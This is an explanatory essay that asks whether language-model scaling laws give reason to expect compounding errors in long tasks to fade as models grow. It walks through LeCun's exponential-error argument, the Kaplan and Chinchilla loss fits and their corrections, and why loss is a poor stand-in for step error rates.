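# Do scaling laws for language models give reason to expect error propagation to fade with size?

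## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train these models on trillions of words, and people use them to draft letters, write software and, increasingly, carry out jobs that take hundreds of steps. Larger models trained on more text predict text better, and the improvement follows a regular curve that researchers call a scaling law. In a long job, however, one early mistake can ruin everything that comes after it. Some people expect this problem to fade as models grow, because the scaling laws show models getting steadily more accurate. Others think the problem comes from the way language models produce text, and that growth can therefore only postpone it.

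### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then picks one token, usually favouring the more probable ones, and appends it to the text. These steps repeat on the lengthened text until the answer is complete. Engineers call this autoregressive generation because each output becomes part of the next input.

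Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 and "Lyon" 0.01. The sampler will pick "Lyon" about once in a hundred runs. When it does, "Lyon" stays in the text, and the network computes every later probability from text that includes it.

Generating text one token at a time does not make mistakes inevitable in principle. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe an optimist who points to the chain rule of probability, which says that the probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A perfect next-token predictor would therefore reproduce any distribution over texts, including the distribution of good answers. Their pessimist replies that real predictors are slightly imperfect, and that these imperfections add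 up over a long text.

Researchers measure the imperfection with a quantity called loss. They show the model real text and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of those probabilities, in units called nats. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6, so lower is better. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, called the irreducible loss. It comes from text often having several reasonable continuations, not from mistakes. After "She ordered a cup of", for example, nobody can be sure whether "tea" or "coffee" comes next.

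Long tasks need measures other than loss. A step is a piece of work that someone can mark right or wrong, such as one addition, one line of a proof or one command to a computer. It may take a single token or several thousand. The step error rate is the chance of getting a step wrong, and the task success rate is the share of attempts in which the whole task comes out right. Loss is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to tokens and averaged over all of them, and most tokens have little to do with whether any particular step is right. Much of the disagreement about long tasks comes from confusing loss, step error rate and task success rate.

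### LeCun's argument

The best-known case for pessimism comes from Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who was then also chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun presented it in March 2023 at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* and went on using it for years. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a talk at MIT that July, drew all possible token sequences as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the text out of the smaller tree. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

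P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Each token stays inside the tree of correct answers with probability 1 − e, and multiplying across n tokens gives the formula (1 − e)^n. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), in restating the argument, gives the example of a 100-token answer, which is correct about 37% of the time at an error rate of 1% per token. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the same decay as a half-life, with the chance of a correct answer halving about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and about every 700 at 0.1%.

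LeCun's e is the chance of leaving a *set* of correct answers, so a harmless change of wording does not count as an error. In their formal version, Bachmann and Nagarajan assume a single correct response and define the error at each token given that all earlier tokens were correct. This makes e much easier to specify, but it limits the definition to tasks with one right answer, such as arithmetic.

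The multiplication also requires errors to be independent, meaning that an error at one token does not change the chance of an error at another. LeCun left this off the 2023 slide, but told Lex Fridman in March 2024 that independence was "a very strong assumption", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The trade publication PPC Land reported that by September 2025 the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors". Miranda adds two more assumptions: that e is the same at every position, and that a text that has gone wrong never becomes correct again. Whether deployed systems meet all these assumptions is an empirical question.

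In posts written just after the debate, LeCun granted that training can make the error rate e smaller, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of answers) may do so too, but he said e would never reach zero. The posts are preserved on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs inevitably err"). In the Fridman interview he explained that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the things people will ask, but the remaining prompts are too many and too varied to cover. On the MIT slide he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He favours a redesign in which the system plans its answer before turning it into words.

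Researchers still worry about error propagation, even though newer models have replaced the ones that prompted the worry. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) proposes a training method to address it. The paper assumes that a model cannot undo an early error on its own, and that the error may then spread through the rest of its reasoning.

The argument shows only that, for any fixed e above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly contain an error. How long that is depends entirely on e. Few people would call a system doomed if its e were one in a million, since the same formula would then give a 10,000-token answer a 99% chance of being correct.

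### The hopeful reply

Scaling laws are fitted formulas for how loss falls as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), training data and computing power. If a lower loss means a smaller e, then scaling up reduces the quantity that LeCun's argument depends on.

Nathan Lambert gives a full version of the reply in Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior*, where he compares language models to chip factories. A chip passes through hundreds or thousands of manufacturing steps, and a small failure rate at each step ruins most of the output. Lambert imagines an answer that is correct only if all 1,000 of its tokens are right. At 99.9% reliability per token, 36.8% of answers are correct, and at 99.99%, 90% are. Someone watching only the final scores would see this tenfold cut in the error rate as a sudden leap.

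Lambert thinks the same arithmetic can apply to agents (models that take actions such as running programs or searching the web), though agents start from a lower accuracy per step. Lambert is more cautious about the wider inference, and admits to having no idea why people associate agents with scaling laws.

The formula supports a pessimistic conclusion equally well. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post, quotes a commenter called Razied who takes LeCun's side. Razied points out that halving the error rate, "a truly outstanding feat", merely doubles the length of text a model can write coherently. Razied and Lambert agree about the arithmetic but differ over how quickly e can fall. A scaling law describes the loss, so it does not directly show how quickly e falls. The optimistic reply must also assume that lower loss reduces the error rate on the steps that matter,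 and does so fast enough to be useful.

Some people hope that scale will reduce e to zero. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, says developers train and evaluate models as though enough scale could make them perfectly reliable on any task, and thinks this assumption is wrong. If the prompt leaves out information that the right answer depends on, no amount of scale will supply it. This objection is strongest for tasks like creative writing, where readers differ on what counts as right. Majumdar says that in arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, the prompt determines the answer and this limit does not apply, so the hope of perfect reliability is most plausible for those tasks.

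### How mistakes spoil a long task

"Error propagation" covers several different things, and keeping a running sum is about the simplest task that shows them all. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) bases its experiments on this task. The model is given a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In the simplest version, each turn names one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the total so far and report the new total. This requires no planning or knowledge from training. In the invented run below, the model makes one mistake, on turn 3.

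| Turn | Word and value | Correct total | Model's total | Addition done correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river, +12 | 12 | 12 | yes |
| 2 | stone, −5 | 7 | 7 | yes |
| 3 | apple, +30 | 37 | 38 | no |
| 4 | chair, +10 | 47 | 48 | yes |
| 5 | bread, −20 | 27 | 28 | yes |

*Accumulation* is the effect in LeCun's formula, where more turns give more chances for an error even if the error rate per turn stays constant. If the model makes an error on 1% of turns, the chance of at least one error is about 5% over five turns and 63% over a hundred.

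*Carry-over* occurs on turns 4 and 5, where the model adds correctly but to a wrong total, so its answers are wrong. Sinha and colleagues separate this from new mistakes by counting a step as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even when that total was already wrong. By that measure the model got four of the five steps right, but it still failed the task. Carry-over depends heavily on the task. A model translating a list of unrelated words could get the third one wrong without affecting the fourth, whereas in a running sum the error stays until the model corrects it or a later mistake cancels it.

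*Self-conditioning*, a term Sinha and colleagues use, means that a model becomes more likely to err after seeing its own earlier errors. For example, it might err on 1% of turns when the transcript is clean and on 3% when the transcript contains several wrong sums. Detecting this requires comparing the same turn across runs with clean and faulty histories. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) suggests that a model may recognize that its output so far is wrong and continue with more errors, as if the text called for them. This explanation fits how models are trained to continue text, but it is a conjecture.

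These effects occur together in ordinary use. Razied describes a model that writes, in its chess commentary, that a queen has been captured when it is still on the board. The model then chooses moves as if the queen were gone, which is carry-over. The commentary also stops resembling anything in a chess book and the moves become nonsense, which may well involve self-conditioning.

Carry-over and self-conditioning begin only after the first mistake, so they do not change the chance of a flawless run. They affect how bad the errors get after that and whether the model can still recover.

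### What "fade" could mean

Suppose a smaller model makes an error on 1% of turns and a larger one on 0.5%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that LeCun's formula holds and any error counts as failure. Has error propagation faded?

Error propagation has faded, if "fade" means fewer failures on a task of fixed length. The success rate on a 100-turn sum rises from 37% to 61%.

Error propagation has also faded if "fade" means that the horizon, the longest task a model completes at a stated success rate, gets longer. At a 50% success rate, the level Sinha and colleagues use by default, the horizon goes from about 69 turns to about 138. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* (2026) puts the accuracy needed for autonomous work in high-stakes settings at 99.9% to 99.999%. By LeCun's formula, a model with a step error rate of 0.1%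 has a horizon of about 693 steps at 50% success and exactly one step at 99.9%.

A longer horizon may not reduce the failures users see, because people tend to give better models longer jobs. If the slip rate halves but users then double the sum to 200 turns, the success rate returns to 37%.

The third possible meaning is that mistakes stop causing further mistakes. The model corrects a wrong total when one occurs, and errors in its transcript do not make new ones more likely. A larger model may slip half as often as a smaller one and still be just as likely to carry a wrong total forward, and errors in its transcript may affect it just as badly. A model could also be free of self-conditioning and still be useless for long sums. If it slipped on 5% of turns regardless of its history, it would complete 100 turns without a slip in less than 1% of attempts.

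## What the Kaplan scaling laws measure

The idea that language models improve predictably with size owes most to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020). Kaplan and colleagues trained a wide range of models, most of them far smaller than those in use today, and fitted simple formulas to their losses. The formulas were accurate enough to influence how the whole field spent its money, but they cover less than their reputation suggests, because they describe only how well models predict text that people had already written.

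### The experiment

Nearly all the models were transformers, the type of neural network used in most current language models. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. These counts leave out the embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers, because the trend was much cleaner without them.

The team trained its models on WebText2, a collection of about 20 million web pages whose links on Reddit had earned at least three points in user votes. The collection contained roughly 23 billion tokens, of which the team reserved 660 million for testing. The models processed text in stretches of 1,024 tokens, or about 730 words.

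To test a model, the team gave it a passage from the reserved text. At each position the model assigned probabilities to the next token based on the real tokens up to that point, and the team averaged the loss over all 1,024 positions. In the earlier example about the capital of France, if the passage continues with "Paris", the model's loss there is 0.02 nats, and "Paris" becomes part of the context for the next position. No tokens are sampled from the model, so "Lyon" can never enter the text.

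Kaplan and colleagues then varied the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computing power. The shape of the network mattered little. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent, so it makes sense to describe a model's size with a single number.

### The formulas and their arithmetic

For models with plenty of training text and training time, the loss followed

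L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13. The formula gives about 4.0 nats for a model with a million parameters and 2.3 nats for one with 1.5 billion. A loss of 2.3 nats means that the model typically gave the real next token a probability of around 10% (the geometric mean).

The exponent, 0.076, determines how fast the loss falls as the number of parameters, N, grows. Multiplying N by r multiplies the loss by r^−0.076, so doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,100, times as many parameters. Training data and computing power have formulas of the same kind, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050 respectively.

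| What grows | Exponent | Loss after doubling it | Loss after a hundredfold increase | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | × 0.95 | × 0.70 | about 9,100 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | × 0.94 | × 0.65 | about 1,500 times |
| Computing power | 0.050 | × 0.97 | × 0.79 | about a million times |

Each row applies when the other two quantities do not limit the model's performance. The computing row also requires developers to divide the available computing well between a larger model and more training.

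These improvements are slow, but the loss is a bad stand-in for e, the error rate per token in LeCun's argument, which could fall faster or more slowly than the loss does. If e fell in proportion to the loss, a model a hundred times larger would make about 70% as many errors, and the length of answer it could complete at a given success rate would grow by only about 40%. That would hardly be a reason to expect error propagation to fade.

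The trend held across the range tested, about six orders of magnitude in parameters, and a power law fitted it much better than the alternatives the team tried, such as a logarithm. On text from other sources, including Wikipedia and collections of books, loss fell with almost the same exponent but was higher by a roughly constant amount. The team had no theory to explain the trend, and wrote that without one it was difficult to say when the scaling laws could be trusted.

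### What the loss leaves out

The test scores the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, rather than marking answers right or wrong. Suppose that after "She ordered a cup of", people write "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%. A perfect model gives exactly those probabilities and has an average loss of 0.67 nats. A model that gives each word 50% has a loss of 0.69. Neither model makes a mistake that matters to someone who wants the sentence finished, and we can't tell from the small difference in loss whether either model can add two numbers.

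The test also didn't require models to complete any task, and nobody graded their output. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to perform better, but in their discussion they left it to future work to find out "whether continued improvement on the loss translates into improvement on relevant language tasks". They added that smooth improvement in the loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do, just as steady economic growth doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it.

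Finally, the models were never given their own output as input. The procedure scores each prediction, discards it, and makes the next prediction from the human text. In training, this is called teacher forcing. The accumulation, carry-over and self-conditioning described earlier therefore could not occur in the experiment. A model that kept making errors after its first mistake when generating text could have the same loss as one that recovered at once.

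A smooth curve also doesn't show that a model has any of the abilities that long tasks need. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers on random walks, in which each token is a point on a randomly generated network and the next token is one of its neighbours. Predicting these sequences mostly amounts to learning a table of probabilities, but the loss still followed power laws about as closely as it does for language. They also reproduced several of the main scaling results for real text using transformers with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens. I would not expect such a model to keep a running sum for long, even though its loss falls along the same kind of curve.

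### Loss and position in the passage

Kaplan and colleagues also measured the loss at each position in the 1,024-token passages. It fell steadily from the early tokens to the late ones, roughly as a power law in the position. Larger models did better at every position except the first, where there is no earlier text to predict from.

This is probably because later tokens come with more evidence. After one word of a news story almost anything could follow, but after 700 words the model has seen the names, the topic and the writer's style. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) formalized this in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. The loss at position n cannot go below the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about the next token given the previous n tokens. They estimated that the gap between this uncertainty and its final level shrinks as n^−0.33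 in a collection of simple children's stories and as n^−0.27 in Wikipedia articles. Doubling the context therefore removes about a fifth of the remaining gap in the stories and about a sixth in Wikipedia.

Claude Shannon's guessing games with human readers suggested that uncertainty about the next character in English text levels off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the measurement with language models and found that in many texts the uncertainty was still falling at around 10,000 characters.

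Cagnetta and colleagues use the same idea to explain why more training text lowers the loss. Correlations between distant tokens are weak, so a model needs a lot of text to distinguish them from chance. With more text, it can use tokens further back. They predicted the data exponent from two measured properties of the language, without fitting anything to the loss curves, and the prediction matched the results for small models they trained from scratch. If this explanation also holds for large models, scale helps partly by improving the use of distant context, which long tasks need.

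The falling curve shows that models benefit from a long and sound context. By position 1,000, the model has 999 tokens of human writing in front of it. A bad prediction at position 200 was never added to that context, so it could not mislead the model later. The curve therefore doesn't measure how models handle a long context that contains their own mistakes, and it is not evidence that they become more reliable as a text gets longer, which is the opposite of what LeCun predicts.

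### The floor under the loss

The formula for L(N) cannot hold at every model size. It gives a loss of exactly 1 nat at 88 trillion parameters and approaches zero beyond that, but zero loss would mean predicting every word with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off in their data, but said the loss must eventually level off "since natural language has non-zero entropy". Their trends for computing power and for data contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats, and they suggested that the loss would flatten at or before that point. They warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

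They also described a thought experiment that shows why the floor matters. Suppose someone adds a string of random tokens to every test passage. No model can predict them, so every model's loss rises by the same amount. The models are no worse than before, but the percentage differences between their losses shrink. The distance from the floor is therefore the better measure, and they noted that a small drop in it might represent a large gain in quality.

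Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the entropy of the text itself. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having trained on only D tokens. Together the two penalties make up the excess loss. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The closeness of 1.69 to the earlier guess of 1.7 is probably a coincidence, because the two teams used different text and divided it into tokens differently.

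The published constants contain an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula fit them poorly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed, and rounding added to the error. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table below uses these values to show the effect of increasing parameters and training tokens tenfold together, at 20 tokens per parameter. The models in the last two rows are much larger than those used in the fit.

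| Parameters | Training tokens | Total loss (nats) | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 0.71 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.31 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.88 | 0.06 |

Each row has about 56% less excess loss than the one above it, while the total falls by 16%, then 8%, then 4%. The total falls more and more slowly because only the excess shrinks, and the excess makes up less of the total each time, from 28% in the first row to 7% in the third. The part of the loss that a better model can remove is still falling at the same rate, even though progress seems to be stopping if you look only at total loss.

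This makes the hopeful reply to LeCun look much stronger. With unlimited data, halving the excess loss takes about seven times as many parameters, while halving the total loss under the 2020 formula takes 9,100 times as many. If e tracked excess loss, it could fall quickly. Whether it does depends on how the remaining excess is spread over tokens, not just on how large it is.

Under the formula, adding parameters is not enough, because a model trained on 200 billion tokens keeps a data penalty of 0.15 nats however many parameters it has. Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same amount of computation as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. The claim that larger models make fewer mistakes is therefore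 about models that also get more data.

### How firm are the exponents?

An exponent of 0.34 is more than four times 0.076, and much of the difference comes from the method of fitting. Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving out the floor can reduce an exponent to less than half its proper value. The way researchers count parameters also matters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites one analysis in which including the embeddings raised the size exponent from 0.135 to 0.366. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed to the small size of most of the 2020 models and to a training schedule that did not suit shorter runs.

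Schaeffer and colleagues found the 2022 results robust in other respects. The 2022 paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but none of the three possible readings changed the fitted constants much. This check covers only one set of experiments, and newer fits suggest that the constants differ for other text or training methods. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports exponents of about 0.205 for parameters and 0.236 for data on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

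The most substantial recent revision changes the formula itself. The 2022 version adds the two penalties, which implies that the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on the amount of data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of training runs and found that it fails. Increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. Their formula raises the sum of the penalties to a power k:

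L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is the 2022 formula. On the two main sets of runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. On code and on the original 2022 measurements, it was between 0.77 and 0.90, so the 2022 formula was nearly adequate there.

The new formula predicts loss better, especially for models far larger than those used to fit it. On the team's own runs, the average error for the three largest models fell from 5.2% of the loss to 0.7%. On a loss of 2 nats, an error of 5% is 0.1 nats, which is most of the excess loss that the table above gives for a model with 100 billion parameters.

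The revision also changes the estimate of the irreducible loss, E. On the team's own runs, E drops from 1.75 under the old formula to 1.14 under the new one. A model with a total loss of 2.25 would then have an excess of 0.50 by the first estimate and 1.11 by the second. On the other set of runs, E falls almost to zero, but Videau and colleagues do not conclude that language has no irreducible loss. None of their models is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data cannot settle how much of it is irreducible and how much is a slowly shrinking excess. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that, in general, an error in the estimate of the irreducible loss distorts the exponent.

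The effect on forecasts is large. The next table shows how much a model must grow to halve its excess loss under each fit, assuming unlimited training data. Under that assumption, the relevant exponent for the new formula is α multiplied by k.

| Fit | Exponent for parameters | Growth needed to halve the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, with no floor | 0.076 | about 9,100 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, correcting the 2022 fit | 0.348 | about 7 times |
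| *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, FineWeb-Edu | 0.205 | about 30 times |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.23 | about 21 times |
| Videau and colleagues, other main set | 0.13 | about 200 times |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since each fit uses different text and its own estimate of the floor. Even so, the spread is a reason to distrust any precise forecast of how fast excess loss will fall. In all the fits, loss keeps falling as models and training sets grow together, at least over the range that researchers have tested. The fits differ on how much of the remaining loss a better model could remove, and the hopeful reply depends on that quantity.

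## From loss to the chance of a wrong step

The hopeful reply to LeCun works only if a lower loss means fewer wrong steps. Researchers disagree about how much excess loss remains, but even an exact figure would not be enough to determine whether wrong steps become rarer, because loss can fall a long way without any change in the step error rate. A tenfold drop in the step error rate can also leave the loss almost unchanged.

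### Loss is not an error rate

Two predictions can have the same loss but different chances of error. If four friends in a story are equally likely to speak next, a perfect model gives each name a probability of 25%. Its loss at that point is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and none of the four names would be a mistake. A model that gives the correct last digit of a sum a probability of 25% also has a loss of 1.39 nats at that digit, but if the sampler draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the digit will be wrong three times out of four.

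The error rate at each step depends on the sampling procedure as well as on the network. Suppose further training raises the probability of the right digit from 0.6 to 0.9, which cuts the loss by nearly 80%, from 0.51 to 0.11 nats. A sampler that draws in proportion to the probabilities then makes errors 10% of the time instead of 40%, while one that always picks the most probable token makes no errors before or after. A small drop in loss can also have a large effect on the error rate. If only two tokens are possible and the probability of the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the loss falls by only 0.04 nats, but a sampler that always picks the most probable token goes from always wrong to always right.

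Averaging the loss over all tokens hides even more. Suppose that 5% of the tokens in an answer decide whether it is right, and that the error rate on those tokens falls from 10% to 1% because the model now gives the right token a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls from 0.105 to 0.010 nats, but the average over all tokens falls by only about 0.005 nats. Even the improved formula of Videau and colleagues missed the loss of their largest models by 0.7% on average, which is about 0.014 nats on a loss of 2, so a loss forecast could be too imprecise to show a tenfold cut in errors. The same 0.005-nat drop could also come from slightly better prediction of tokens that don't affect whether the answer is right, such as commas.

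Loss puts an upper limit on errors. Where only one token is right and the model gives it probability p, the chance of sampling a wrong one is 1 − p, which is never more than −ln p. The error rate at such positions therefore cannot exceed the average loss there. If these positions make up 5% of the text, their error rate cannot exceed 20 times the average excess loss over the whole text.

This limit is too loose to be very useful. In the corrected 2022 fit, a model with a trillion parameters has an excess loss of 0.06 nats, which gives a maximum error rate of 120%. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% would require an excess of 0.0005 nats, which by the same fit would take nearly six more tenfold increases in both parameters and data. The limit covers the worst case, in which all the excess falls on the decisive tokens. Real models probably do much better, but the scaling law does not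 show how much.

### Splitting the loss into parts

One response is to look for a part of the loss that tracks mistakes more closely. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rank of the right token, meaning the one that actually came next in the text. The error at each position is the number of other tokens to which the model gives a higher probability, so it is 0 if the right token ranks first and 4 if four others rank above it.

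Let p_e be the share of positions with error e, and let Q_e be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave the right token at those positions. C is the sum of all the Q_e, and q_e is Q_e divided by C. The loss then splits exactly into three terms:

loss = −Σ p_e ln p_e + Σ p_e ln(p_e / q_e) − ln C

Yan and colleagues call the first term error-entropy, which measures how widely the ranks are spread. The middle term, self-alignment, is the mismatch between how often the right token has each rank and how much probability the model typically gives it at that rank. The term ln C, which they call confidence, lowers the loss when the model puts more probability on right tokens without changing their ranks.

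Suppose that at eight of ten positions the right token has a probability of 0.7 and ranks first, and at the other two it has a probability of 0.2 and ranks second. The average loss is 0.61 nats. Error-entropy contributes 0.50 of this, the confidence term 0.11 and self-alignment almost nothing. In the earlier example, the right digit's probability rose from 0.6 to 0.9 but its rank did not change, so the entire drop in loss came from confidence.

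The team computed the three terms for 32 public models with about 14 million to 70 billion parameters, from families such as GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen. They used 1,000 documents each from Wikipedia, the web collection C4 and code on GitHub. For each term they fitted a power law in model size. The table gives R² for all the models together, which is the share of the variation between models that the power law accounts for.

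| Text | Whole loss | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| C4 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| GitHub | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that only error-entropy follows a power law, and that the loss as a whole appears to follow one because error-entropy makes up most of it. The results within single model families support this less clearly. For the Qwen models, a power law also fitted self-alignment well, with an R² between 0.85 and 0.95. On C4, a power law fitted the whole loss slightly better than error-entropy for both Pythia and GPT-2.

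Error-entropy made up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. The team offers this shrinking share as the reason the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a pure power law predicts. The irreducible loss would cause the same slowdown, and their fits contain no term for it, so I don't think we can distinguish the two explanations from this experiment.

Error-entropy is not an error rate. In the earlier example of "tea" and "coffee", a perfect model ranks "tea" first, so the right token comes second in 40% of cases, and the model's entire loss is error-entropy. If the right token came second every time, error-entropy would be zero even though every top choice would be wrong. The decomposition usefully removes the effect of confidence, but it still counts harmless variation in wording as error.

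### Sudden jumps in accuracy

Tasks with one right answer avoid the problem of harmless variation. On such tasks, accuracy often stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. Researchers called these jumps emergent abilities and discussed them widely for several years. The jumps seemed to show that smooth loss curves are a poor guide to what a model can do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring method caused most of the jumps in ability. They assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power law, and they take the probability of a right token to be exp(−loss). To get the probability that a whole answer is right, they multiply this across its tokens, as LeCun does, though they acknowledge that the errors are not really independent.

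For a five-digit answer, the effect looks like this:

| Chance that a digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

Someone who counts wrong digits sees steady progress, while someone who marks whole answers sees the success rate take off.

The team tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. As model size increased, whole-answer accuracy jumped for the longer answers, but the number of edits needed to correct each answer fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92%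 of the jumps that others had reported appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer.

This supports Lambert's account of why steady progress can look like a leap, but it does not connect the published scaling laws to the step error rate. The value exp(−loss) equals the chance of a right token only when exactly one token is right at each position and the loss is measured on those tokens alone. A loss of 2 nats on ordinary web text gives exp(−2), or about 14%, but that figure does not measure accuracy on any task.

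Partial credit for correct digits can also mislead. If the correct total of a sum is 9,037, an answer of 2,037 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. The three correct digits do little to help a later step that uses that answer.

Some jumps in performance remain even when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective (2024)* tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. Performance began to improve only when the training loss dropped below a threshold, and the threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous scores, such as the probability of the right option.

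Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, traced some jumps in performance to random variation in training. They trained small transformers on additions of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40, using hundreds of random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the examples. At many sizes the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, and the share that did well rose gradually with size. The split remained when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

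They found something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. They randomized its last layer in 80 different ways and trained each copy further on a mixture containing 10% exam questions. Some copies scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around 25% or better. Randomizing a layer is an artificial way to imitate separate training runs, which would cost too much at this scale. Still, the results suggest that for some skills, a model's size determines only the odds that it will learn them. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models (2025)*, likewise concludes that continuous scores smooth out some of the jumps in performance but not all.

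### Wrong options matter too

Accuracy is hard to predict from loss even on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to give the correct answer a higher probability than the other options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and traced how the models' raw probabilities on each question became the final score.

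They measured how strongly the score on each question correlated with training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer. Only about 40% did when the score was the right answer's share of the total probability of the listed options. Marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

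A model's loss on the right answer can fall while its accuracy gets worse, because a wrong option can gain more probability than the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong one 1%, with the rest going to wordings not on the list. A larger model gives the right answer 4% and the wrong one 5%. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.9 to 3.2 nats, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster needs to know how the probability of specific mistakes changes with size, which the average loss does not show. The same should hold for an agent choosing between two plausible commands, although the experiment covered only multiple-choice questions.

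### How well loss predicts accuracy in practice

Despite these problems, loss often predicts accuracy quite well. The usual method has two stages. Developers predict the loss from the number of parameters and the amount of data, and then convert it into accuracy using a curve fitted to smaller or less-trained models. *ShapleyLaw (2026)* uses the curve

accuracy = a × exp(−loss) + b

with a and b fitted separately for each task. On six English tasks, R² was between 0.84 and 0.996. That is a close fit, but it describes models already in the data, which is easier than forecasting new ones.

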